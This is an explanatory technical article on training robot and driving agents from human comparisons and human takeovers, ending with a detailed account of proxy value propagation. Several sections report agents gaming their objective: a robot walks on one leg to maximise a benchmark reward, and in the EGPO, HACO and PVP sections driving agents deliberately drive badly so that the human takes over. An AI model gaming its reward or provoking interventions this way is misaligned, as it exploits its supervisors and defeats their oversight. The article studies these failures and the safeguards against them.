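A further trial showed that human judgement can improve on a benchmark's own reward. A two-legged robot trained on that reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, while another trained with 200 human comparisons walked on both.

### Getting more from each answer

Some robot-arm tasks still needed thousands of queries, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) also trains the reward model on pairs of clips from the replay buffer that nobody has compared. When the reward model predicts with high confidence which clip a teacher would prefer, the program treats that prediction, called a pseudo-label, as a real answer.

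A wrong pseudo-label would reinforce the model's own mistake, so the program accepts a pseudo-label only if the predicted probability is above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. With the Bradley-Terry formula, 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6 between the two totals, so the clips of the car behind the bus, with a gap of 1.0, would not qualify. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 made the results worse. Park and colleagues say pseudo-labels help because they push the model towards clear-cut predictions on behaviour that no teacher has judged.

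SURF also cuts the clips, because a teacher who prefers one clip to another should usually have the same preference between slightly shorter or shifted versions. One answer can therefore provide several training examples. Pseudo-labels and cutting each helped alone, and the combination worked best. With a scripted teacher, SURF learned to open a window with 400 queries, while PEBBLE needed 2,500.

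### Asking about what the agent does now

Asking about the clips the reward model is most uncertain about often works little better than asking about random ones, even though those questions seem the most useful. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The replay buffer still holds clips from the agent's earliest attempts, and the reward model may well be uncertain about them. But if the car has already learned to stay on the road, an answer about two ways of spinning in a car park will not improve its driving. In a simple test where an agent had to cross a square to a goal, the usual selection rules often picked clips from places the agent no longer visited.

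The QPA method draws its questions at random from only the agent's most recent attempts. It also takes half of each training batch for the Q network from those attempts, where the reward model is most accurate. Drawing even a fifth of the questions from the whole buffer made the results worse. With the same number of scripted answers, QPA outperformed PEBBLE and SURF on six walking and running tasks, although it used a single reward model and no measure of uncertainty.

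QPA did less well in the tests in *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), where it succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts on average over six robot-arm tasks, the same as PEBBLE. Its success rate ranged from 90 per cent for locking a door to 26 per cent for closing a window. Recent behaviour may be a poor source of questions before the arm has found anything useful to do, because every recent clip looks equally bad.

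SENIOR selects pairs of clips in which the arm moves a good deal and in clearly different directions. It discards clips in which the arm stays near one spot, because comparing two nearly motionless clips reveals little about the task and is easy to get wrong. It also gives the agent an extra reward for visiting places that are common in the clips shown to the teacher but rare in its recent experience. These two changes raised PEBBLE's average success from 53 to 86 per cent. They raised the average for MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the Q network predicts the teacher's answers, from 54 to 97 per cent. All these agents had the same small budgets, between 250 and 1,000 queries per task, which is why PEBBLE did worse here than in its original tests.

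Ni and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, 20 times per task. Their best version opened a door in 85 per cent of attempts and closed a box in 60 per cent, compared with 50 and 10 per cent for PEBBLE. But they had trained the policies in simulation with a scripted teacher, for which no pair of clips is harder to compare than another. The results therefore show that clips with clear motion are informative, but not whether people find them easier to judge.

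### Replacing the person with a vision-language model

Another way to save people's time is to get the comparisons from a vision-language model, which can answer text questions about images. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the teacher in PEBBLE with such a model, so a person only has to describe the goal in a sentence. The program gives the model two images from the agent's experience and asks it to describe how well each one achieves the goal. It then gives this analysis back to the model and asks which image better achieves the goal. If the answer is that neither is clearly better, the program discards the pair. The rest, including the relabelling, works as in PEBBLE.

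The method suits tasks in which a single image shows progress, such as opening a drawer. A single image would not show whether a car is braking smoothly.

Wang and colleagues preferred comparisons because scores from these models can be noisy and inconsistent, much as Christiano and colleagues had found with people's scores. Whether comparisons are the better choice is still in dispute. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) has the model rate each piece of behaviour instead, and reports that this uses the model more efficiently. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) keeps the comparisons but drops the reward model. It uses supervised learning to train the policy directly on answers from Google's Gemini model, so it has no stored rewards to relabel.

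Large models are slow and can be expensive to query. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller model for most of the comparisons. The smaller model scores each image in a clip by how closely it matches the task description, adds up the scores and labels the clip with the higher total as better. This takes less than a hundredth of a second, compared with about five seconds for a Gemini query, but the labels are often wrong.

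The program therefore checks each label against the reward model. It keeps the label if the two roughly agree, and reverses it if the reward model gives it a probability below one in a thousand. It sends some of the pairs in between to a more reliable teacher, and the small model also learns from that teacher's answers. Ghosh and colleagues matched PEBBLE's performance on eight Meta-World tasks with 50 to 80 per cent fewer queries to the reliable teacher.

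Starting from a small model already adapted to a related task reduced the number of queries needed from 25,000 to 2,500 in the best case. At the 2017 contractors' speed, that would cut the answering time from at least 20 hours to between two and four. The main experiments do not identify the reliable teacher, but the large number of answers suggests it was a script. With Gemini as the teacher, the method halved the number of queries.

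The strongest recent results come from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, who looked at when vision-language models can answer at all. They took pairs of images from recordings of successful robot-arm movements and asked five models which image was closer to the goal. The averages depended heavily on how far apart the images were in the recording:

| Frames between the images | No answer | Correct when the model answered |
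|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The models were very accurate when the difference was easy to see. But these recordings show steady progress towards the goal, and a half-trained agent's fumbling may be harder to judge.

SPEAR trains a small network to predict whether the vision-language model will give an answer, and multiplies this probability by how informative the answer would be. In a drawer-opening test, SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach a 30 per cent success rate, while RL-VLM-F needed 1,640. The two methods received much closer numbers of usable answers, 676 and 729, so SPEAR needed fewer queries mostly because it avoided questions that the model could not answer.

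SPEAR handles the agent's aimless early behaviour differently from PEBBLE. The vision-language model first writes a rough reward function in code, based on measurements such as the distance between the gripper and the handle. The agent practises with this function until it stops improving, then switches to the reward model trained on comparisons. After the switch, the agent still takes random actions for some stretches to keep its experience varied.

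Over six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR reached an average success rate of 88.9 per cent by the end of training, compared with 65.1 per cent for RL-VLM-F and 51.4 per cent for PEBBLE with a scripted teacher. It is odd that PEBBLE did worst of the three, since its teacher's answers always matched the true reward, so the gap must come from other parts of the methods, such as how they explore or which questions they ask. A reward that a model wrote as code, without any comparisons, achieved 63.4 per cent and slightly beat SPEAR at opening a window. The comparisons clearly help, but some of SPEAR's success is due to the warm-up.

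Wu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm from scratch, using a vision-language model instead of a person to compare clips. The model was small enough to run on a local computer. The arm learned to open a drawer after 720 comparisons, to open a window after 660 and to push a ball after 500. Learning to open the drawer took about 18,000 steps, or roughly five hours of movement. Each attempt lasted 50 steps, and someone had to put the drawer back by hand after every attempt, about 360 times in total.

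## What can an agent learn when a person takes over the controls?

A person can take over while the agent is driving, instead of comparing clips afterwards. Suppose the simulated car drives itself for 90 steps and, near the end, starts drifting towards a traffic cone on its right. The person takes the wheel, steers around the cone for ten steps and hands back control. The takeover suggests that the agent's action at that moment was unwanted, that the person's actions were better, and that the steps the person left alone were acceptable. The methods before proxy value propagation differ mainly in which of these three pieces of information they use.

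### Labelling every state the agent visits

Ross and colleagues address distribution shift with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the oldest of these methods, which does not need interventions. The expert gives the correct action for every state the agent visits. The program adds these labels to the recorded demonstrations, trains a new policy on all the data and repeats the process.

With cloning, the worst-case extra cost grows as T²ε. With DAgger, it grows only in proportion to T:

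J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

J is the total cost over T steps, ε is the error rate in imitating the expert, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. In the earlier example of a car making 1,200 decisions a minute, the worst case for cloning was 144 mistakes. At the same error rate, if the expert could recover from any mistake while adding at most 5 to the total cost, DAgger's formula allows an extra cost of 0.6 plus the constant. But if some mistakes are beyond recovery, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's limit is then no better than cloning's. The two error rates also differ in meaning, because DAgger's covers the awkward states that the agent gets into, where the expert may be harder to imitate.

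In the cone example, the expert would have to label all 100 steps. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second robot task with 20 actions a second needs 600 labels per attempt, and that people often get such labels wrong.

DAgger can also let the expert drive some of the time. At each step, the expert has control with probability β and the agent with probability 1 − β, and β shrinks from round to round. This works if the expert is a computer program, but Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* why it is impractical with a person. If β is 0.5, only about half of a human driver's corrections have any effect, and the driver cannot tell which. The steering seems to lag, so the driver turns the wheel harder and the car overshoots. The program then stores these exaggerated movements as examples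 of good driving. Setting β to 0 is no better, because then the driver's steering has no effect on the car.

### Copying only the corrections

HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger, lets the person decide when to switch. The person takes over when the car leaves what they consider a safe region, and keeps control until they choose to give it back. The program adds only the person's actions to its data and clones them together with a set of initial demonstrations. With the usual squared error, the loss is

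loss = Σ ‖π(s) − a_h‖², over the initial demonstrations and all corrections

where π(s) is the policy's action and a_h is the person's. From the drive past the cone, HG-DAgger keeps the ten corrected steps and discards the other 90.

Kelly and colleagues tested this with a human driver on a real car, which had to weave between parked cars that existed only in simulation. On five test layouts, the behaviour-cloning policy left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. That is too little driving to prove much. In more extensive simulated tests, HG-DAgger also learned faster, while DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the person had control less of the time. This fits the lag explanation, although the experiment did not test it directly.

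HG-DAgger uses the moments when a person takes over to set a warning threshold. Its policy consists of several networks, and how much their outputs differ serves as a measure of uncertainty. The program records this measure at each takeover and sets the threshold to the average of the most recent quarter of the values. In simulation, the trained car had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in a state above the threshold as when it started below it. HG-DAgger uses this measure only to assess the finished policy, not to train it.

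*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a small counterexample to show that cloning corrections alone may not teach a policy to avoid situations that need correcting. A policy that drifts towards the cone on every drive and then swerves exactly as the person did has no error on the ten corrections, yet the person would have to keep taking over. A policy that never approaches the cone also has no error, so the corrections give no reason to prefer the one that stays away. The initial demonstrations should help in practice, since they show a car that stays out of trouble.

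### Keeping the steps nobody corrected

Mandlekar and colleagues' method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), also clones the steps the person left alone. It stores the person's steps and the agent's steps separately and draws equally from both:

loss = average of ‖π(s) − a_h‖² over the person's steps + average of ‖π(s) − aₙ‖² over the agent's steps

Here aₙ is the agent's own action. With 10 human steps and 90 agent steps, each human step counts nine times as much as an agent step.

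Training an agent to copy its own actions is meant to keep the new policy close to the old one. If the program trains only on corrections, the policy may change a great deal and start making new mistakes in situations where the person never corrected it. The extra weight on human steps suits robot tasks in which success depends on a few precise movements, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine, because people tend to intervene at those moments.

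Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on two simulated robot-arm tasks, with people controlling the arm by moving a smartphone. Each person gave 30 demonstrations and then intervened over three rounds. These were the success rates at the end:

| Training data and method | Threading a rod through a ring, one person | Making coffee, average of three people |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
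| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Without the extra weight on interventions, IWR reached only 74.7 per cent on the threading task, so keeping the agent's steps was not enough. IWR still reached 87.3 and 85.6 per cent when trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger, so the improvement came mostly from how it used the data. All these figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best version of the policy saved during each training run.

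IWR treats every step before the takeover as acceptable, so in the cone example it clones the drift along with the good driving. Peng and colleagues make the related criticism that IWR does nothing to suppress the actions that probably caused the person to intervene.

### Using the moment of takeover

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) uses all three pieces of information. It gives each action a score Q(s, a) and picks the action with the highest score. The person's behaviour sets constraints on these scores, and each broken constraint adds to the loss:

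Acceptable step: max(0, B − Q(s, a))

Unwanted step: max(0, Q(s, a) − B)

Correction: Σ max(0, Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a_h)), over all other actions a′

Spencer and colleagues write Q as a cost, so their signs are reversed. The threshold B separates good enough actions from bad ones, and its exact value does not matter, so they set it to 0. If the drift towards the cone has a score of 0.4, it adds 0.4 to the loss, and training lowers the score until it reaches 0. An acceptable action that already scores above 0 adds nothing, because the agent only has to drive well enough that the person does not intervene.

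The program also has to determine where the unwanted steps begin. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as unwanted, because their car planned its path 15 steps ahead. In the cone example, this gives 75 acceptable steps, 15 unwanted ones and 10 corrections. Marking too many steps would label some good driving as unwanted.

One experiment tested EIL on a real one-tenth-scale car with a human expert. The task was to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. EIL needed 311 steps of human control before it consistently avoided collisions, while HG-DAgger needed 223. Behaviour cloning still failed after 1,680. But EIL drove more smoothly than HG-DAgger. After 24 rounds, its steering had a jerkiness score of 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human. HG-DAgger probably weaved because it had learned mostly from emergency swerves.

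Later work supports marking a stretch of driving instead of a single action. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real human interventions and compared the Q value of the agent's action with that of the best available action. The ratio between them was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. People instead took over after periods when the agent's progress had stalled or reversed. This is also a problem for methods that treat every step without an intervention as acceptable, because the person may have been losing patience for some time before taking over.

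Other researchers model the person's decision to intervene more explicitly. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats the timing of a correction as a sign of how much error the person will tolerate. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) trains a policy together with a model of when people intervene. The model assumes a takeover is more likely when the person's preferred behaviour is better than what they expect from the robot by more than a certain margin. Steps without a takeover therefore also provide information, and a handful of interventions can be enough to learn a policy. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) turns each intervention into comparisons, some from before the takeover and some from after it, and learns a separate value function from each group.

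*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies how much an agent can learn from an emergency stop alone, with no correction afterwards. The agent starts with a partly trained policy, which seems necessary in practice because a stop does not show the agent what to do instead.

### Learning values from a trained expert

EIL does not connect scores from one step to the next, so the designer has to choose the 15-step window. TD learning can connect them automatically by passing values back from later steps. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines TD learning with interventions in a method called EGPO. Its main version still uses the task reward, and the expert is a trained network instead of a person. The expert takes over whenever it would have been very unlikely to choose the agent's action.

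EGPO trains its Q network with the loss

loss = ½ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + β [Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, aₑ)]

leaving out a bonus for varied actions. The first part is ordinary TD learning. The second applies only during takeovers, and it lowers the value of the agent's action aₙ and raises that of the expert's action aₑ. The weight β here has nothing to do with DAgger's coin toss.

An agent trained this way can learn to cause interventions on purpose. The expert drives well and collects reward, so the agent may find that the easiest way to get a high return is to drive so badly that the expert always takes over. EGPO therefore limits the number of intervention steps per drive, and the policy maximises

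return − λ (intervention steps − limit)

The program raises λ when there are too many interventions and lowers it when there are few. Without the limit on interventions, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road and never completed a test drive alone. With it, the agent succeeded in 85 per cent of test drives, compared with the expert's 86 per cent. A version without the task reward still reached 79 per cent, which suggested that interventions could replace most of the reward's contribution. In a small trial on a single map, a human supervisor replaced the network, and the agent reached 90 per cent after 15,000 steps.

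### How HACO learns without a reward

The same group then removed the reward and made the person the expert. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, call the new method HACO. Its Q values are proxy values, meaning that they come from the person's behaviour and not from a reward. The loss is

loss = [y − Q(s, a)]² + I(s, aₙ) [Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, a_h)]

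y = γ [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

where a is the action the car actually took, a′ is the agent's choice in the next state, and I(s, aₙ) is 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. The term with α is the bonus for varied actions. During the ten steps beside the cone, the second part of the loss raises the value of what the person did and lowers the value of what the agent wanted to do. TD learning then passes these values on to other steps, including those the person left alone.

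This brings back the danger that the agent will cause interventions on purpose. The person's actions create high values beside the cone, and TD learning can pass them back to the very drift that led there. HACO therefore adds a cost at the first step of each takeover, which depends on the angle between the agent's action and the person's:

C = 1 − cos(aₙ, a_h)

Suppose an action consists of steering and throttle, where positive numbers mean steering right and accelerating. The agent chooses (0.3, 0.4), which takes it towards the cone, and the person chooses (−0.6, −0.8), steering left and braking. These actions point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1 and the cost is 2, the maximum. If the person reacted late and the agent had already begun to steer left and brake with (−0.3, −0.4), the cost would be 0. The agent would be braking only half as hard as the person, but the formula doesn't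 account for the strength of an action.

A second value function, Q_int, predicts the total of these costs, and the policy maximises both the proxy value and the variety of its actions while keeping the predicted cost low:

Q_int(s, a) = C + γQ_int(s′, a′)

policy objective = Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) − Q_int(s, a)

With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 2 at the takeover adds about 1.81 to the predicted cost of drifting ten steps before it, as long as the agent would still drift into the same takeover. HACO can therefore learn to avoid drifting toward the cone without a fixed window like EIL's.

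The methods use the three pieces of information as follows:

| Method | Agent's action was unwanted | Person's action was better | Steps left alone were acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Not used | Cloned, for every state visited | Not used |
| HG-DAgger | Used only for the doubt threshold | Cloned | Discarded |
| IWR | Not used | Cloned with extra weight | Cloned |
| EIL | Low scores for the steps before takeover | Higher score than any other action | Scores above the threshold |
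| HACO | Lower value, plus a cost at the takeover | Higher value | No cost, and used to pass values between steps |

### HACO's experiment with human drivers

Li and colleagues tested HACO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own roads. The car had to reach a destination while avoiding traffic, cones and warning triangles. One person supervised each training run with a steering wheel and pedals, and pressed a paddle beside the wheel to take over. The agent trained in 50 scenes, then drove alone in 50 others.

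Over three runs, training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person was in control for an average of 8,316 of them. The intervention rate fell as the agent improved. The table compares HACO with the strongest reinforcement learning method in the experiment, which was SAC with a task reward and penalties for collisions:

| | HACO | SAC with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |
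| Collisions during training | 30 | about 2,770 |
| Success when driving alone | 83% | 82% |
| Collisions per test drive | 0.79 | 0.73 |

HACO ended up driving no better than SAC, but it needed far less experience and caused far fewer collisions during training. The human expert succeeded in 98 per cent of drives with 0.16 collisions per drive, so there was still much room for improvement. Behaviour cloning on an hour of recorded human driving succeeded in only 1 per cent of drives. This is a weak baseline, however, since cloning had reached 57 per cent in the EGPO experiments with about seven times as much data, all from the trained expert.

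Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method, again with human drivers. Without the cost for interventions, the agent drove towards the road boundary and never succeeded. With a fixed cost of 1 for every takeover, it stayed parked at the start. People often react late, so a fixed cost can punish an agent that is already correcting itself. Success fell to 40 per cent when people took over less often and for longer. Some of these tests were run only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the parked car and the drive towards the boundary are clear failures.

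In CARLA, HACO trained on camera-like overhead images for 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes. It succeeded in 35 per cent of drives in a new town, the same rate as a standard method trained with reward for 500,000 steps.

HACO's agents also drove cautiously and often gave way at junctions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the human drivers, who usually slowed the car down when they intervened. Peng and colleagues report that the agents also drove jerkily, forgot things they had learned, and struggled with behaviour that was rarely needed but crucial. They developed proxy value propagation to try to fix these problems.

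## How does proxy value propagation work?

Proxy value propagation (PVP) keeps HACO's idea of setting Q values from a person's behaviour. Peng and colleagues changed the loss, how experience is stored and how the agent acts while the person watches, and they dropped HACO's separate cost for interventions. PVP is added to existing algorithms that learn Q values. For driving, they added it to TD3, an off-policy method for continuous actions from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018). For a grid game with only a few possible actions, they added it to DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network.

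### One step of training

PVP has two replay buffers, neither of which contains rewards. The agent buffer holds the steps in which the person did not intervene, and the human buffer holds the steps in which the person was in control. In the earlier drive past the traffic cone, the first 90 steps go into the agent buffer and the ten corrected steps go into the human buffer.

Each step of training runs as follows:

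1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action aₙ.
2. If the person is holding down the takeover button, the car carries out the person's action a_h. Otherwise it carries out aₙ.
3. The simulator moves the car to the next state s′. The program stores (s, aₙ, s′) in the agent buffer, or (s, aₙ, a_h, s′) in the human buffer if the person was in control.
4. The program draws a random batch of past steps, half from each buffer.
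5. It adjusts the Q network to reduce the sum of two losses, the proxy value loss and the TD loss.
6. It adjusts the policy towards actions with higher Q values.

The main driving simulators run at ten steps a second, and the program updates the agent once per step, so the agent keeps learning while the person watches. Peng and colleagues advised people to keep full control for the first drive or two. This gives the human buffer some complete examples of driving before the agent starts driving.

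### Labelling two actions

The proxy value loss applies only to the human buffer:

proxy value loss = [Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, aₙ) + 1]²

The loss is smallest when the person's action has a Q value of +1 and the overridden agent action has a Q value of −1. Suppose that at the first step of the takeover, the Q network assigns 0.2 to the person's action and 0.4 to the agent's. The loss is 0.8² + 1.4² = 2.60. Training raises the Q value of the person's action and lowers that of the agent's action, which changes faster at first because it is further from its label.

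With a few discrete actions, the agent then picks the one with the highest Q value. Steering is continuous, so the policy network needs a direction in which to move. Peng and colleagues train it with the usual loss for this kind of algorithm, averaged over the states in the batch:

policy loss = −Q(s, π(s))

Suppose the agent steered right at 0.3 and the person steered left at −0.6. If the Q network's values fall on a straight line between the two labels, steering at −0.15 has a value of 0, and steering further left raises the value. The policy follows this slope towards the person's action.

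However, the labels fix the values of only two steering angles. An angle of −0.9 has no label, and the network may well continue the same slope and give it an even higher value than −0.6. The policy loss has no term that ties the policy to the person's action. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, name this as a weakness of PVP. Their version for real robots, PVP4Real, adds a behaviour cloning loss on the person's actions to the policy loss.

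PVP4Real also writes the labels as +B and −B, where B is any positive number. Doubling B would double every value the labels produce without changing the order of the actions, so the choice of B matters little in principle. Both versions use 1.

The person usually holds the button for several steps, and the loss labels every action the agent proposes during this time −1. By the ninth step beside the cone, the agent might propose exactly what the person is doing. That action then has labels of both +1 and −1, which cancel out because the proxy value loss is smallest at 0, halfway between them. But if the agent proposes braking slightly more gently than the person, and just as safely, that action can still receive an undeserved −1.

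### Passing values to other steps

The labels cover only the ten steps in which the person was in control. To give values to the other 90, PVP uses TD learning with the reward removed:

TD loss = [Q(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]²

Here a is the action the car actually took, and Q̂ is the slowly changing copy of the Q network that supplies the targets. This loss applies to both buffers, and the Q network minimises the total:

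Q loss = proxy value loss + TD loss

The agent would learn nothing from the TD loss alone. If every Q value is 0, every target is 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the loss is already zero. Any other starting values shrink toward zero, because each update replaces a step's value with 99 per cent of the next step's value. The human labels are therefore the only intended source of value.

Estimation errors can be an unintended source of propagated value. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that the maximum of several imprecise estimates is too high on average. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. At least one is too high in three cases out of four, so the maximum averages 0.05, and TD learning passes this error to earlier steps. TD3 counters this by training two Q networks and using the lower of their two values in the target. OpenAI's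 *Twin Delayed DDPG* explains that the policy learns from only the first network and is updated less often than the Q networks.

The slow copy also delays the spread of values. After each update, it moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current network, so it takes about 138 updates to cover half the distance to a new value. At ten updates a second, that is about 14 seconds of driving.

PVP applies TD learning to the steps the person left alone, whereas IWR clones them. Peng, Liu and Zhou argue against cloning because some of those steps lead to the next takeover, and copying them can make errors accumulate. TD learning uses these steps only as evidence of where an action leads, which is reliable even if the action was poor.

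### What happens one step before a takeover

The following example of how the labels spread is based on Peng and colleagues' equations and the standard TD3 target, as their paper does not include a worked example. In state A, the car is drifting towards the cone and the person does nothing. The agent's action takes the car to state B, where the person overrides the agent. Suppose the Q network has already fitted the labels at B, so the person's action has a value of +1 and the agent's action has a value of −1.

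In the DQN version, the target for the step at A uses the best action at B:

0.99 × max(+1, −1) = +0.99

The agent's drift towards the cone therefore gets almost the same value as the person's correction. The value also spreads to earlier steps, so the step ten before the takeover gets 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

The TD3 version does not search for the best action at B, because it cannot compare every possible steering angle. Its target uses the action that a slowly changing copy of the current policy, π̂, would choose:

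target = γ × min[Q̂₁(s′, π̂(s′)), Q̂₂(s′, π̂(s′))]

Before the agent has learned the correction, this policy would still steer towards the cone at B. That action has a value of −1, so the target at A is −0.99. Once the agent has learned to do what the person did, the target at A is nearly +0.99.

| Version | Action used at B | Target for the step at A |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | The best action, which is the person's | +0.99 |
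| TD3, before the agent has learned the correction | The overridden action | −0.99 |
| TD3, when the policy is halfway between the two | An action with a value of about 0 | About 0 |
| TD3, after the agent has learned the correction | An action close to the person's | Nearly +0.99 |

The DQN and TD3 versions can therefore give opposite values to the same step. Peng and colleagues write the TD loss with a maximum, which describes DQN exactly, but they used TD3 for all their driving experiments. A reader who applied the equation literally to those experiments would get the wrong sign for these values early in training.

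The TD3 version gives sensible values in the car example. Until the agent learns to steer around the cone, training lowers the value of drifting towards it, even though the person never labelled the drift. Once the agent has learned this, drifting is less of a problem and its value rises. In the DQN version, the drift has a high value from the start. *Q-OIL* identifies a similar backward spread of value as harmful in a method that gives a bonus for interventions.

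HACO's targets also used the agent's own next action, but without a separate cost for interventions, its agent still drove toward the edge of the road. This choice of target therefore can't fully explain why PVP needs no such cost. The form of the two methods' losses suggests another reason.

### How the TD loss weakens a label

The example assumed that the person's action at B has a value of exactly +1. In fact, the car carried out this action, so the TD loss applies to it too. If q is its value, y is its TD target and both losses count equally, training minimises

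[q − 1]² + [q − y]²

which is smallest at q = (1 + y) / 2, halfway between the label and the target. The result depends on the next state, C:

| Situation at C | TD target y | Value of the person's action at B |
|---|---|---|
| The person is still in control, and the agent would still choose an action worth −1 (TD3) | −0.99 | 0.005 |
| The action used in the target has a value of 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The person stays in control for a long time, and the agent has learned to agree | 0.98 | 0.99 |

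In the middle row, the person's action ends up with a value of 0.5 instead of 1. This lowers the target one step earlier, at A, from 0.99 to about 0.50. The drop occurs in the DQN version, and in the TD3 version once the agent has learned the correction. So 0.99 is close to an upper limit, and typical values will be lower.

The car never carried out the overridden action, so that action has no TD target and keeps its label of −1. The agent can therefore still learn from the pair. Even in the first row, the person's action has a value of 0.005 and the agent's has −1, so the policy should still move towards the person's action. The TD loss can cut the gap between the two values from 2 to about 1, but it cannot reverse their order as long as the other values stay between −1 and +1.

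In standard TD3, the target for the last step of a drive is just the reward, because there is no next state whose value could be added. Proxy value propagation uses no reward, so that target is 0 whether the car has arrived safely or hit a wall. The agent therefore gets no direct credit for arriving and no penalty for a crash that the person failed to prevent. It reaches the destination because it has learned higher proxy values for the actions the person took on the way there.

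### Drawing equally from both buffers

Interventions become rare as the agent improves, and the few that remain tend to come at critical moments. HACO stored all its experience in one buffer and sampled from it at random, so the agent's steps soon far outnumbered the person's. Peng and colleagues found that agents trained this way could forget what people had taught them. Some failed to accelerate at the start of a drive, even though the person had shown them how several times.

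Suppose that after 40,000 steps, the person has been in control for 2,000 of them, including four one-second demonstrations of pulling away, or 40 steps. With batches of 100, as in one of the driving simulators, the two ways of sampling compare as follows:

| | One shared buffer | Half from each buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps per batch | 5 | 50 |
| Steps that show how to pull away, per batch | 0.1 | 1 |
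| Agent steps per batch | 95 | 50 |

With balanced buffers, each update includes on average one example of someone pulling away, instead of one every ten updates. IWR also samples human and agent steps equally, but uses them for cloning rather than TD learning. Without the balanced buffers, PVP's training became unstable and the agent drove much worse.

However, balancing only increases the share of human steps as a whole, so pulling away is still one human step in 50. If a person spends most of the time correcting small drifts, those corrections will fill the human buffer, and a rare emergency will still make up a tiny part of each batch. Late in training, half of every batch may also consist of corrections to mistakes that the agent stopped making long ago.

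### Why the labels are not rewards

Peng and colleagues explain why a simpler method cannot work. That method would give a reward of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the overridden action, then run ordinary reinforcement learning.

A TD update needs the action, its reward and the next state. All three are available for the person's action. The car never carried out the overridden action, so there is no next state from which to compute a target. Finding that state would require letting the car do what the person had just prevented, which is unacceptable on a real road. This rules out the −1 as a reward, leaving only +1 for every step under human control. PVP avoids the problem because its label is already a Q value and does not depend on the next state.

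A reward of +1 alone also teaches the wrong lesson. An agent that drives perfectly is never corrected and earns 0. An agent that drives badly enough to keep the person in control earns +1 at every step, and with a discount of 0.99 the return is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Even one ten-step takeover is worth about 9.6. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned to misbehave so that the person would take over, and it never learned the task, however much the person helped. EGPO and HACO needed safeguards against the same behavior.

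PVP's labels can also give a positive value to steps that lead to a takeover, as the DQN example showed. But that value can never be much above 1, no matter how long the person drives, because training pulls each step's value back towards the same label. The agent therefore has much less to gain from keeping the person driving.

### The link to Conservative Q-Learning

PVP's loss closely resembles one developed earlier for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* why ordinary TD learning often fails there. The Q network has learned only from the recorded actions, but the targets depend on actions that the new policy would choose. The policy favours actions with high estimated values, so it tends to choose actions whose values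 are overestimated. An offline agent cannot try these actions, see the poor results and correct the values.

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) therefore lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of the recorded ones:

CQL loss = α [Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, recorded action)] + ½ [TD error]²

The weight α sets the strength of this adjustment. The TD error is the difference between a Q value and its target. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value will, with high probability, not exceed its true value. The estimated values of individual recorded actions may still be too high.

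Multiplying out the squares in PVP's loss shows the connection:

[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, aₙ) + 1]² = 2 [Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, a_h)] + Q(s, aₙ)² + Q(s, a_h)² + 2

The first part is the CQL adjustment, with the overridden action in place of the policy's action and the person's action in place of the recorded one. The constant 2 at the end has no effect on training. PVP adds the two squared Q values. HACO used the CQL adjustment without them.

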